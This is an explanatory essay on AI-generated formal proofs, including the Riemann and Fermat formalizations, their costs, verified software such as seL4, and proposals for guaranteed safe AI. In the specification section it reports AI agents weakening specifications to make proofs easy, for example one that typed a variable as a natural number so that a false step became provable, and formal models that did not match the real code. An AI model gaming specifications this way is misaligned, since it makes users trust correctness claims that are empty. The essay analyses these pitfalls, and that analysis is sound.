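Within hours of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil, president of the American Mathematical Society, revealed that Alessandro Masullo of Stanford also had a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, produced without AI. 凤凰网 reports that Masullo had worked on the problem for twelve years and that the number theorist Brian Conrad had spent months reviewing the work. Vakil had wanted to give Masullo another year to polish the 940-page draft, but Alpöge's announcement forced them to publish it early.

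Mathematicians soon raised questions about the draft, several of them with the help of AI models. IANS (2026) reports that Vakil thinks Masullo has to resolve these questions before anyone can accept the proof. The draft still needs referees, who will face the same difficulties that the Kepler referees had with Hales's text.

Alpöge's result does not help referees much. It establishes that Masullo's conclusion is true, but a true theorem can have a wrong proof, as the polynomial example shows. Referees also can no longer discredit the draft by finding a counterexample to something it implies about the zeros. If the draft is correct, though, it will offer an argument that one person wrote and can explain to others, which Alpöge's release did not.

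### The objection that nobody understands the proof

Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede, philosophers who write about mathematics, think this difference decides the matter. *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* argues that proofs have served mathematics because people can understand and share them. Anyone proving a new theorem had to grasp the ideas that make it true, and those ideas were then applied to other problems. A proof also gives readers a reason to believe the theorem without taking anyone's word for it, since in principle they can check every step themselves. On this view, a formal proof that no person can follow may establish that a theorem is true and still fail to do what mathematicians want from a proof.

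The objection is older than AI-written proofs. In 1979 the computer scientists Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis published *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, an attack on formal proofs that programs are correct. They argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem through a social process of reading the proof, explaining it to colleagues, finding simpler versions and using the result elsewhere, which exposes mistakes. They thought a formal verification could not earn the same trust because it is so long and tedious that nobody wants to read it, so it never goes through this process.

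The 1979 argument no longer holds up well as an argument about trust. The Riemann proof did go through a fast social process, but people concentrated on the statement, the compiler and the kernels instead of the 17 million lines. Reading has also proved less reliable than the argument assumes. For example, the false step in Walter's proof came to light only when AI agents had to formalize it.

Friedman believes theorems that Lean has verified, but he regards that belief as an appeal to authority, because he does not know a result is true until he has studied it and convinced himself. He borrows an example from the mathematician David Bessis. Anyone who tries to picture a straight line meeting a circle in three points will soon see why it can meet the circle in at most two, but a Lean certificate for the same fact does not provide that experience.

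Friedman is right about what he gains by studying a proof, but mathematicians already take most results on authority, as De Toffoli and Duede concede. Few of the people who cite Almgren's 1,728 pages or the classification of finite simple groups can have checked them. For those users, a Lean check replaces trust in an author and a referee with trust in software that anyone with a large enough computer can rerun. This is more reliable, but they lose the assurance that someone understands the argument and could answer a question about it.

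Hales has a different view of what proofs are for. What matters to him is that mathematics is consistent and reliable enough to support "science and civilization". By that standard, a theorem serves its purpose once it is certain. The Riemann hypothesis is a good example, because mathematicians had spent decades proving results that assume it. In 1976, for instance, Lowell Schoenfeld showed that if the hypothesis is true, a standard estimate for the number of primes up to *x* is off by less than √*x* · ln *x*/(8π) whenever *x* is at least 2,657. When *x* is a trillion, the error is at most 1.1 million in a count of about 37.6 billion primes. Alpöge's proof made Schoenfeld's result and many others unconditional, without anyone needing to understand it.

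New work of this kind appeared within days. *A consequence of the classical Lindelöf Hypothesis for the density of zeros* (Pintz, 2026) uses a consequence of the Riemann hypothesis to limit how many zeros a large class of related functions can have in part of the complex plane. Pintz cites the Lean-verified proof as the reason his assumption now holds. The argument would have been just as valid a year earlier as a conditional theorem, so the verification mainly changed the result's status.

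After looking at Anthropic's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, Buzzard replied that AI-written formal proofs are now "robust enough to be built upon", in a comment reproduced in a forum discussion under a post by jlebar (2026). The October release partly supports him. *Formal Proof of an Anisotropic Calderón Uniqueness Theorem* lists several people who have built on OpenAI's results in Lean. Peter Murphy used a formal theorem about the zeros of the zeta function to prove facts about class numbers, which measure how far unique factorization fails in certain number systems. Sela Navot and Jeroen Zuiddam independently extended OpenAI's bound on the number of operations needed to multiply matrices from complex numbers to all number systems in which one can divide. DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis had thought that people could not generalize or reuse formal verifications, but Murphy reused one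 and Navot and Zuiddam generalized another.

But reuse depends on how well people organise the code. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) warn in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that formalizing everything as quickly as possible would at best waste resources and more likely do lasting damage. They support a large, coordinated effort, which they think could greatly expand what mathematicians can explore. Buzzard therefore accepts part of the objection. Correct but badly organised code is of limited use even to people who do not care whether they understand the proofs.

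Anthropic does not seem to have answered De Toffoli and Duede directly. Its closest statement, from August 2026, predates the Riemann proof. It described an earlier result about the zeta function, which Claude had found after being asked to work on the Riemann hypothesis, and said that such models can "extend the impact and reach of mathematicians' ideas". Alpöge and another Anthropic mathematician, Ralph Furman, studied Claude's argument to see how it related to earlier work, while Claude and a colleague formalized it. People at the company thus tried to understand that result as well as verify it. In November the verification came first, and the shorter version of the code followed five days later.

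The objection is strongest for the Riemann hypothesis, for the same reason that Hales's reply is attractive. Number theorists already assumed the hypothesis in their work, and most expected it to be true. Much of what they hoped to gain from a proof was therefore a new idea about why the zeros lie on the critical line, which they might use on other problems. On 20 November they had certainty about a statement that few of them doubted, but hardly any of the ideas they had hoped for.

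But "nobody understands it" may be true only for the first weeks after a release. OpenAI's October papers included a proof of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, which excludes zeros from part of the region where the full hypothesis allows none. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), human experts had unpacked this proof by 19 October, less than two weeks after its release, and one of them called its implications "staggering". Those experts had a paper to work from, which is a much better starting point than the Lean code that anyone explaining Alpöge's proof has to use. Two days after the release of Alpöge's proof, Rubinstein's draft had thirteen unproved hypotheses, a fair measure of how much was still unexplained.

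## What the campaigns cost

AI companies publish the line counts and running times of their formalizations more readily than the costs. Axiom does not seem to have released a cost for the classification of finite simple groups, nor Anthropic for the Riemann hypothesis. The best public record of costs comes from an earlier Anthropic project, which formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in August 2026.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

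Hardly anyone doubted Fermat's Last Theorem. Wiles announced a proof in 1993, but a reviewer's question exposed a gap. Anthropic recounts that Wiles took a year to close it, with help from his former student Richard Taylor, and published the 129-page proof in 1995. On his blog Xena, Buzzard put his own confidence at 99.9 percent and said most number theorists were completely sure. But the theorem was a famous test for proof assistants and the last one left on Wiedijk's 20-year-old list of 100 formalization challenges. Buzzard had a five-year grant of £1 million for a formalization that would assume results from the 1980s.

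The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem works by contradiction. If *aᵖ* + *bᵖ* = *cᵖ* for some prime *p* of at least 5, then *y*² = *x*(*x* − *aᵖ*)(*x* + *bᵖ*) defines an elliptic curve, just as the triple 3 + 125 = 128 gives a curve in Mochizuki's argument. Wiles and Taylor showed that such a curve is modular, meaning it matches a modular form, a highly symmetric function. Theorems of Barry Mazur and Kenneth Ribet then lead to a second modular form, of a type that does not exist. A complete formal proof has to include all these theorems and the theory behind them, which Buzzard estimates at thousands of pages.

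Tianyi Peng, an Anthropic researcher who also has a group at Columbia University, wanted to see how far Claude could get. In the first attempts, the agents soon lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. About 7 percent of the final non-boilerplate code comes from these failed runs. The agents succeeded after Peng's team moved them to Prove2Me, an open platform that he and his Columbia colleagues had built.

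As Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Prove2Me*, agents get in one another's way when they fill gaps in a shared set of files. A change to one lemma can force Lean to recompile everything that depends on it, and several agents may need to edit the same file. The Prove2Me platform stores every theorem separately from its proofs. An agent posts a formal statement with "sorry" in place of the proof, and nobody can edit the statement afterwards. Other agents may use it at once, before anyone proves it. To prove A, an agent can post B and C together with a proof that they imply A. B and C then become open tasks, and the platform marks A as proved once both have proofs. An agent working on B never has to load or compile A.

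Agents can also submit disproofs. While formalizing a theorem about networks, one agent disproved a lemma that another had proposed. The first agent added a missing boundary condition, and the corrected lemma went into the proof. Each statement has a plain-language description, so agents can search for an existing result before writing a new one.

According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, the successful run lasted from 7 to 17 August. People wrote no mathematics and no Lean apart from the one-line goal. Peng occasionally set priorities, with remarks such as "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority". Other agents usually checked that a statement was true before work on it began, which caught several false ones early. The agents overestimated how long the work would take. On the morning of the fifth day, they estimated in their shared plan that the rest of Mazur's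 theorem would take one to three weeks, and they finished it that evening.

The final proof uses 29,511 theorems, with about 533,000 smaller lemmas inside their proofs. It is 13 million lines long, or 10.5 million without boilerplate. The agents produced about six billion output tokens (word fragments). They ran on an internal model that Anthropic describes as roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1.

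Two external programs, comparator and the independent kernel nanoda, accepted the proof, and comparator confirmed that it proves Mathlib's own statement of the theorem. Buzzard ran comparator himself. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that he also had an AI agent list every line that was neither a definition nor a proof. He read the roughly 100 lines it found, which only defined a convenience tactic. The formalization turned up no known mistake in the literature. In Buzzard's view, it follows the early papers faithfully and "adds nothing" to them.

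The Next Web attributes the entire difference between the failed runs and the successful one to Prove2Me. That is plausible, since poor coordination caused the failures. But Chen and colleagues warn that they cannot separate the platform's effect from that of stronger models in their other projects, and nobody seems to have published a controlled comparison.

### Sphere packing and textbooks

The 2026 work on sphere packing concerns the same question as Flyspeck, but in higher dimensions. In 2016 Maryna Viazovska proved that the densest packing of equal balls in eight dimensions places their centres on a lattice called E₈ and fills π⁴/384 of the space, or about 25 percent. Her proof needs no calculation on the scale of Hales's. Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies had shown that any function with certain properties gives an upper limit on the density, and Viazovska found one whose limit is exactly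 the density of E₈.

In March 2024 Viazovska and Sidharth Hariharan started a project to formalize the proof in Lean. Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8*, report that they had a blueprint and about 20,000 lines when Gauss, an AI system from the company Math, Inc., took over in February 2026. Gauss finished in five days and brought the code to 80,000 lines, later cut to 60,000. According to Math, Inc.'s *Completing the formal proof of higher-dimensional sphere packing* (2026), the team had expected the work to take another six months.

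Gauss then formalized the 24-dimensional case in two weeks, using only the published paper. The code for the two cases peaked at 500,000 lines, and Gauss trimmed it to about 200,000. Math, Inc. has not disclosed how much computing this took. The speed caused problems for the people already at work. Scientific American reports that Hariharan's group had reserved part of the eight-dimensional proof for a student's undergraduate thesis.

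Costs are easier to find for formalizations of textbooks. In *130k Lines of Formal Topology in Two Weeks*, Urban (2026) describes using an AI agent to formalize a large part of James Munkres's topology textbook in the proof assistant Megalodon. He wrote a script that sent the agent the same short prompt whenever its session had been idle for a minute, which happened perhaps 1,000 to 2,000 times. Two weeks of a $200 monthly subscription cost about $100. *Munkres' General Topology Autoformalized in Isabelle/HOL* (2026) reports a later formalization of all 39 sections of the book in 85,472 lines. It took 24 working days, and about 83 percent of the interaction with the agent was automatic.

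Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues (2026) ran some 30,000 Claude agents at Meta for a week on a graduate algebraic combinatorics textbook of more than 500 pages. In *Automatic Textbook Formalization*, they estimated the cost at about $100,000, or $200 a page, which is about a thousand times what Urban spent for the same number of lines. They think a team of experts would cost as much or more in salaries.

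Most of the gap comes from how the two projects ran and how they were priced. Urban paid a flat fee for one agent, whereas Gloeckle and colleagues priced every token at public rates, and about half of their input tokens went to agents cut short by technical problems. Urban's textbook was also more elementary, and he had not finished formalizing it. The projects that Chen and colleagues ran on consumer subscriptions cost $200 to $600 each. In one of them, six agents formalized a textbook on decision-making under uncertainty in 13 days, producing 151,000 lines. A flat fee may not cover what the provider spends, so these prices are a poor guide to the resources used.

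### The campaigns side by side

In the table, "est." marks an estimate, and "unknown" means that no published figure was found. The other figures are counts or dates that the projects recorded, often rounded.

| Campaign | Source proof | People and agents | Elapsed time | Labour or tokens | Lines of formal code | Computing time to check | Errors found in the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
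| Kepler conjecture (Flyspeck) | about 300 pages and three calculations | 22 authors | 11 years 7 months | 20 person-years (est.) | 500,000 (est.) | about 5,000 processor hours | one serious gap, hundreds of small errors |
| Liquid Tensor Experiment | unknown | 24 people | 19 months | unknown | 90,967 | unknown | two slips that worried Scholze |
| abc conjecture (Project LANA) | four papers | about 12 people | unfinished | unknown | unpublished | none yet | one step without a proof |
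| Sphere packing, dimension 8 | about 40 pages for both dimensions | 7 authors, other contributors and Gauss | 23 months, the last 5 days with Gauss | unknown | 60,000 | unknown | none reported |
| Sphere packing, dimension 24 | see dimension 8 | Gauss | 2 weeks | unknown | about 120,000 | unknown | none reported |
| Combinatorics textbook | over 500 pages | 30,000 agents | 1 week | 83 billion input and 561 million output tokens | 130,000 | unknown | none reported |
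| Fermat's Last Theorem | 129 pages, with thousands behind them (est.) | small team, dozens of agents | 11 days | 6 billion output tokens, input unknown | 13 million | nearly 20 times Mathlib's, on 96 cores | none reported |
| Classification of finite simple groups | 15,000 pages (est.) | 31 people, dozens of agents | 24 days | unknown | 43.1 million | unknown | 34 noteworthy, one of them a false step |
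| Navier–Stokes with an outside force | OpenAI's own paper | unknown | 17 hours, after 88 to find the proof | unknown | unknown | unknown | none confirmed |
| Riemann hypothesis | no readable proof | Alpöge and Claude | unknown | unknown | 17 million, later 76,000 | unknown | no source to compare |

Formalization campaigns now take much less time. Flyspeck took nearly 400 times as long as the Fermat run, although the two proofs differ too much for an exact comparison. The number of errors found depends more on the source proof than on the money spent. Flyspeck and the classification started from long proofs that nobody had fully checked, and both campaigns found faults. Experts had already studied the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem for three decades.

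The Riemann proof showed that line counts are a poor guide to the work involved. People wrote Flyspeck's half million lines by hand, while an AI system can add a million lines with little human work.

### An estimate in money

The Next Web reports that Fable 5.1, the public model Anthropic compares with the one it used, costs $50 per million output tokens. At that price, six billion output tokens cost $300,000.

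Hales estimates that Flyspeck took 20 person-years, but there is no published salary bill. If each person cost $100,000 a year, including overheads, the labour would have cost $2 million. At $50,000, closer to the cost of a doctoral student, the total would be $1 million, and at $150,000 it would be $3 million. The Fermat run, at a list price of $300,000 for its output tokens, therefore looks three to ten times cheaper. Because Anthropic runs its own model, the list price is an upper limit on what those tokens cost the company, but it leaves out several other costs.

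The largest cost is probably input. An agent rereads much of its earlier conversation at every step, and the provider charges for that reading, though at a discount for text it has stored. In the textbook project, the agents read 148 tokens for every one they wrote, and Gloeckle and colleagues estimate that output made up only $14,000 of their $100,000 cost. If output made up the same share for Fermat, the total would be about $2.1 million, as much as Flyspeck's labour. Input may have been a smaller share for Fermat, because Prove2Me spares agents much of the rereading and the textbook project wasted many tokens. If half of that project's input cost was waste, its total without the waste would have been about four times its output cost, and the same multiple would put Fermat at $1.2 million. Buzzard wondered whether Anthropic had spent more than his £1 million, which the published figures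 don't rule out.

The six billion tokens also appear to cover only the successful run, not the failed attempts before it. They exclude Anthropic staff salaries, the work of building Prove2Me, and the cost of training the model.

The estimate also leaves out the cost of Mathlib, the library the Fermat agents started from. The agents also adapted 106 files from two other projects, including Buzzard's. Hales puts Mathlib at 2.5 million lines. Flyspeck took about one person-year per 25,000 lines, and at that rate Mathlib represents 100 person-years, or $10 million at the salary assumed above. The true cost is probably higher, since Mathlib's contributors polish their code far more than Flyspeck's did. Every project that uses Mathlib shares this cost, so only a small part belongs to Fermat, but without the library the agents would have had much more to write.

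Formalizing a major theorem now appears to cost between a few hundred thousand and a few million dollars at public prices. The saving in money over Flyspeck is uncertain, but far less expert labour and waiting time are needed. Smaller projects have become cheap enough for individuals. In three days, Anthropic's researchers used three personal subscriptions to formalize Vinogradov's theorem (every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes).

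### Costs that have not fallen in step

Checking that the formal statement matched the original was easy for Fermat's Last Theorem, since Mathlib already had a vetted statement and, as in Axiom's campaign, a mistake in an intermediate statement could not invalidate the result. This checking takes more work when people want to rely on many separate results, as they do with a textbook. Gloeckle and colleagues had 340 target theorems and definitions, which their agents reviewed and the researchers only spot-checked. Chen and colleagues cite an audit in which only about 43 percent of the formal statements were judged faithful to their sources, though all had proofs.

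Prove2Me tries to make this checking easier, but the person who proposes a project must still confirm each of its central statements individually. An AI agent that has not seen the source translates the Lean statement back into ordinary mathematics, and the person compares the translation with the source. In one translation, of a statement about factorials, the agent pointed out that the Lean version also covers *n* = 0. Someone who cannot read Lean could notice this, but would still have to know whether the original theorem covers that case.

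Definitions caused the most trouble in the combinatorics textbook. The agents defined one basic object three times, and their attempt to merge the definitions briefly produced a fourth. They also struggled with the Bender–Knuth involution, a rule for exchanging two neighbouring numbers in a table, which takes the textbook five pages to define. They wrote two faulty versions, one that skipped a required matching step and another that changed the wrong entries. Agents readily proved the lemmas that happened to hold for a faulty version. When a lemma failed, they recorded counterexamples but did not trace the problem to the definition. The researchers had to interrupt the run several times and order a thorough review of what was blocking progress.

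Compiling now takes more computing power because AI-written proofs are much longer. Lean was sluggish when Buzzard moved between files of the Fermat proof, even on a 96-core machine with 500 GB of memory that Anthropic lent him, and he found the proof easier to read as web pages. By comparison, a laptop can check the text part of Flyspeck.

Tidying the code is a large job too. Hariharan and colleagues found that generating the sphere-packing proof was easier than cutting it from 80,000 lines to 60,000. Some of Gauss's proofs ran to hundreds of lines. It also repeated the same patterns instead of putting them in a shared lemma, and proved facts as trivial as 4 = 2 + 2. The Fermat proof is not yet in a form that Mathlib would accept. The Next Web reports that Mathlib has about 3,000 proposed changes open, with more than 600 in active review, and that it does not accept reviews by AI systems.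 Its reviewers are volunteers with limited time, so the queue grows when proofs are written faster.

Cleaning up formal proofs may be starting to take less work. Gauss did much of its own trimming, and Anthropic drastically shortened the Riemann proof within days. In November 2026 Axiom released a formal version of the Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,500 pages on algebraic geometry. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* describes the 16 million lines of code as a reusable library in which every entry links back to the original text. But someone will have to update the code as Lean and Mathlib change, which was hard even for the much smaller Liquid Tensor Experiment.

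People still have to work to understand a proof. Buzzard's grant also pays for additions to Mathlib and for an interactive document that will let readers explore a modern proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. He is still working on both, and he doubts that Anthropic will write such a document, since its agents formalized the older proof. The sphere-packing group had similar aims. Its members never doubted Viazovska's result, but they wanted to understand it better and build a library for later work. Gauss completed the formal proof without fully meeting either aim, and the group is still working out how closely Gauss's code follows their blueprint.

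## Which disputed AI outputs can be given a formal statement

Formal proofs are now cheap enough to consider for many disputes about what AI systems produce, but cost is only one obstacle. In the mathematical cases, a formal check could end an argument if three conditions held:

1. The parties disagreed about whether a conclusion follows from its premises.
2. They accepted one formal statement as the claim in dispute.
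3. They accepted the axioms and anything else that the proof takes for granted.

The Kepler conjecture met all three conditions. Everyone agreed on what the theorem meant, and the referees doubted only whether the text and calculations proved it. In the official account of Flyspeck, Hales and colleagues list HOL Light's three axioms: an infinite set exists, two functions that always give the same output are equal, and the axiom of choice. A mathematician who rejects the axiom of choice, as a few do, could agree with every step and still not accept the conclusion. The two sides of the abc dispute have never agreed on a formal version of the disputed step.

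Of the outputs AI systems produce, programs come closest to meeting these conditions. Predictions about the physical world and claims that an AI system is safe are harder to state formally.

### Programs and the seL4 kernel

A program is already a formal text. Once someone has defined in a proof assistant what each instruction does, a claim about the program's behaviour is a mathematical statement. The benchmark *AlgoVeri* (2026) distinguishes the specification, a formal contract that defines correct behaviour, from the implementation, the code that runs. The proof shows that the code meets the specification for every possible input.

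Testing cannot show that a program is free of errors, even when the tests run every line. In *seL4*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues give the example of a few lines of C that divide the smaller of two whole numbers by the larger. Testing the code on 4 and 2, then on 8 and 16, runs every line and finds no error, but the code fails on 0 and −1 because it then divides by zero.

The seL4 microkernel is the core of an operating system and runs with full control of the hardware, so a bug in it can compromise the whole system. In 2009 a team in Australia finished a proof in Isabelle that seL4's C code always follows its specification.

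The proof connects three descriptions of the kernel. The most abstract one specifies what the kernel does but not how. For example, it lets the kernel run any ready task next, or stay idle. The middle description chooses the next task by a definite rule based on queues and priorities, and the third, the C code, implements the queues with pointers and arrays. The team proved that the middle description allows everything the C code does, and that the abstract one allows everything the middle one allows. It follows that the kernel never crashes, never reads outside an array and always finishes a call.

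The kernel has 8,700 lines of C, and the proof covers 7,500 of them. The proof takes 200,000 lines of Isabelle, or about 27 for each line of C it covers. Klein and colleagues estimated that the proof took about 20 person-years, the same as Hales's estimate for Flyspeck. Eleven of those years went into seL4 itself and the rest into tools and libraries. They expected a second kernel of this kind to need only six. Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, gives a figure of 25 person-years on its website, which also includes designing and writing the kernel.

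The step from the middle description to the C code alone uncovered 160 bugs, of which testing, early use and automatic analysis had found only 16. Changes to the code took a lot of work to prove again. One improvement that touched less than 5 percent of the code took about a person-year.

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what users still have to take on trust. The hardware must work as the formal model predicts, and devices that write directly to memory must not overwrite the kernel. The proof also leaves out about 340 lines of assembly code and the 1,200 lines of C that start the kernel. It does not rule out an attacker learning secrets from how long operations take. On some processors the team has removed one earlier assumption, that the compiler is correct, by verifying the compiled program too. Klein and colleagues say that the proof takes "7,500 lines of C code out of the equation",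 so a sceptic has to look for problems in the assumptions or the specification.

Testing also provides evidence that such proofs work. The seL4 website quotes researchers who spent about six years of processor time looking for errors in CompCert, a C compiler with a similar proof. As of early 2011, it was the only compiler they had tested in which they could not find any wrongly compiled code.

### AI systems that write code and its proof

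Kleppmann (December 2025) argued in *Prediction* that AI would make this kind of work affordable. He would rather have an AI system prove its code correct than have people review it, because the proof checker would reject any invalid proof.

In 2025, models could write code and prove that it met a formal specification, but only for small problems. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, gave models 12,504 formal specifications and asked for code with a proof. The models succeeded on 82 percent of the problems in Dafny, 44 percent in Verus and 27 percent in Lean. Dafny and Verus are verification tools that leave most proof steps to an automatic solver, while Lean requires a more explicit proof. The three sets of problems also differed, so the success rates are not directly comparable.

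Larger proofs were still difficult in early 2026. In March, *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) described two reasoning models that tried to prove a typical theorem from seL4. Both identified its source, but neither could use the project's main tactic correctly, even after several rounds of error messages. By July, *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) reported that an AI agent had written all the proofs of an expert-level Coq library for software verification. A program around the agent stopped proofs that ran forever and rejected any that left a gap or silently dropped a lemma.

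Writing both the code and its proof is harder when a project has many connected parts. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) turned 43 real software projects into Lean tasks with 2,705 specifications in all. The best agent completed 27 projects, and ten were not completed by any agent tested. On the unsolved projects, agents tended to work on one specification at a time instead of building reusable lemmas.

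The largest results of the autumn concern existing software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) explains that Anthropic's researchers automatically converted the libraries' existing fuzz tests into specifications. Fuzz tests run a program on generated inputs and check for crashes. Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes causes a crash. The proofs fill about 180 million lines of Rocq, and the work uncovered hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed.

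Anthropic's result covers far more code than seL4's but proves much less about most of it. A library that never crashes can still return wrong answers, whereas seL4's proof covers everything the kernel does. In a dispute, though, both sides can readily accept the narrower specification, because hardly anyone would defend a memory error. A published standard can also give both sides a specification they accept. For example, Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format follows the format's official description.

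In November Google DeepMind applied a similar approach to the messaging app Signal. Kohli and Chaudhuri report in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (2026) that AI agents verified its core cryptographic protections down to machine instructions, using millions of lines of Lean. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), the proof covers a small test program for one-to-one messaging, not all of Signal's code library. It therefore does not yet resolve doubts about the security of group chats.

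The parties also have to trust the checking software. Verus accepts a program when an automatic solver, itself a large program, reports that no counterexample exists. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, Philipp (2026) had AI agents build checkers that require a certificate for each such report, much as HOL Light checked the multipliers for Flyspeck's linear programs. The work exposed faults in five solvers and three existing proof checkers. Each piece of software comes with a list of everything a user must still trust, and an automatic check fails if the code contains an unproved assumption missing from the list.

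### A specification that a useless program satisfies

Suppose an AI system writes a program *f* to sort lists of numbers, and its user asks for a proof that it works. They agree on this specification:

for every list *L*, *f*(*L*) is in ascending order

If the formal specification of a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that ignores its input and always returns an empty list satisfies it, because an empty list has no two numbers in the wrong order. A proof that this program meets the specification would be correct, even though the program is useless.

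Requiring the output to have the same length as the input does not help much, since a program could return a list of zeros. Requiring it to contain the same numbers is better, but a program could still turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3. The missing condition has to count repetitions:

for every list *L*, *f*(*L*) is in ascending order, and every number occurs in *f*(*L*) exactly as often as in *L*

For 3, 1, 3 the only acceptable answer is now 1, 3, 3. Every list of whole numbers has exactly one acceptable answer, but the specification does not limit the running time. A program that tries every possible order until it finds the right one also passes, but 20 different numbers have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, and checking a billion a second could take 77 years. A proof that the program meets this specification therefore does not settle a user's complaint that it is too slow.

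Real specifications can also omit properties that users need. Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a version of zlib in Lean (kirancodes, *log who watches the watchers*). Its main theorem states that compressing any data under one gibibyte and then decompressing it returns the original (de Moura 2026, *Lean*). A pair of programs that copy their input unchanged would also satisfy this theorem, because it doesn't require the compressed file to be smaller or readable by other software. Lean-zip also passed zlib's test suite, which is good evidence on such points but not a proof. A later search ran the program 105 million times and found two bugs, both in parts that the proof did not cover (Bowne and Spindler 2026, *Formally Verified Code*).

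A specification can also be too strict. If the sorted list had to keep the input's order, no program could satisfy the specification on the input 3, 1. In the Vero benchmark, agents may submit a formal proof that no program can satisfy a specification, and these proofs exposed several errors that human reviewers had missed. They can't detect a specification that is too weak, like the one that accepts an empty list. To find those, someone has to write bad programs on purpose and see whether they pass. Philipp's tests of this kind produced a checker that passed verification although it printed "verified" every time it rejected a certificate, because the proof covered the checker's decision but not the message it printed.

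An AI agent has a reason to prefer a weak specification, since it makes the proof easier. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) cites an AI system that had to formalize a deliberately false step, that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). The system declared *x* to be a natural number, and no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the false claim became provable.

Tolmach and Klaus also warn that an agent may prove a theorem about the wrong program. If it reads code in one language and rewrites it in Lean by hand, the theorem holds for the rewritten version. When researchers asked Claude for a formal model of Etcd, a widely used database, it essentially returned the published description of Etcd's underlying algorithm. That formal model passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Formal models written by leading AI systems scored near 100 percent for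 correct syntax and about 46 percent for agreement with the real code. Anthropic and Google DeepMind reduced this risk by reasoning about compiled instructions.

People can agree that a program is "formally verified" and still disagree about whether it works. Keles (2026) points out in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that the phrase covers many different things. The parties first have to name the property they care about, and some properties cannot be expressed in a given formal language (Wayne 2026, *What TLA+ can and can't check*). A formal check can settle whether an AI-written program is free of memory errors, but it can settle whether the program does what a customer wanted only after the customer has accepted a specification.

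### Predictions about the physical world

Suppose an AI system predicts that a car travelling at 20 metres per second will stop within 30 metres. If the brakes slow the car from speed *v* at a constant rate *a*, it stops in a distance of *v*²/(2*a*). At 8 metres per second squared this gives 25 metres, and Lean could check the derivation. On a wet road the rate might be only 4, and the car would need 50 metres. The formula holds in both cases, so a person who doubts the prediction will dispute the value of *a* or the assumption that it stays constant.

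A theorem with a weaker assumption can narrow that dispute. It can state that the car stops within 50 metres if the braking rate varies but never falls below 4. The parties then don't need to agree on an exact rate, and engineers can test whether the brakes always achieve the minimum. But a kernel cannot certify those measurements. The seL4 proof likewise does not hold if a cosmic ray changes the computer's memory, and its developers say that assumptions about the physical world "have to be validated by other means".

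OpenAI's Navier–Stokes theorem has the same limitation. The equations treat a fluid as continuous, but water consists of molecules, so the theorem is not evidence that the flow of water in a pipe will ever blow up.

For many predictions, there is no model that both sides would accept. If an AI system predicts that a new drug will help most patients, its critics can't point to one disputed number, such as the braking rate, because no agreed set of equations describes how a patient's body responds.

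AI systems increasingly use data to learn world models, which predict the consequences of an action. Yu (2026) surveys research on these models in *Towards Safe World Models* and concludes that accurate predictions do not establish safety. Errors can also enter through observations, memory or planning, and can persist when the system updates its model. A model might predict ordinary driving almost perfectly and still be wrong about the rare skid in which an accident happens.

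### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes a way to formally state the claim that an AI system is safe. The system would come with a quantitative guarantee built from three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system and its surroundings behave, a safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier produces evidence that the system meets the specification within the world model. That evidence could be a proof or a comparable assurance, such as a bound on a probability.

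For a self-driving car, the world model might contain the braking equations, a minimum braking rate and limits on how fast pedestrians move. The specification might require the probability of hitting a pedestrian to be below one in a million per journey. The verifier would have to establish this for every situation the world model allows. A regulator could read the specification and challenge the assumed limits without understanding the car's neural network.

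Dalrymple and colleagues argue that the world model need not be complete, in response to the objection that nobody can model the whole world. They say the right level of detail depends on the specification and on where the system will operate. The model should include every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of caution, as when it assumes only a minimum braking rate. They also allow a set of models or a probability distribution over several.

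This is a good answer for a car or a factory robot, since engineers already work with such limits. It is much weaker for a general-purpose assistant that talks to millions of people, because the relevant effects include how people act on its advice, and those effects have no reliable upper limit.

Doubt about the model can also matter more than the guarantee. Suppose a proof shows that the probability of harm is below one in a million, but there is a 1 percent chance that the real world lies outside the set of models. The overall risk could then be as high as about 1 percent, and lowering the proven bound to one in a billion would hardly change that. Critics who put the chance at 20 percent could accept the proof and still refuse to use the system.

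A second difficulty is defining harm. The proposal requires only that a specification correspond to a property people want the system to have, so developers can choose narrow properties. "This program never opens a network connection" is easy to formalize, but "This assistant never manipulates its user" is not, because people disagree about where persuasion ends and manipulation begins. Proving several narrow properties gives developers useful guarantees, but it does not prove the system safe in the sense most people understand.

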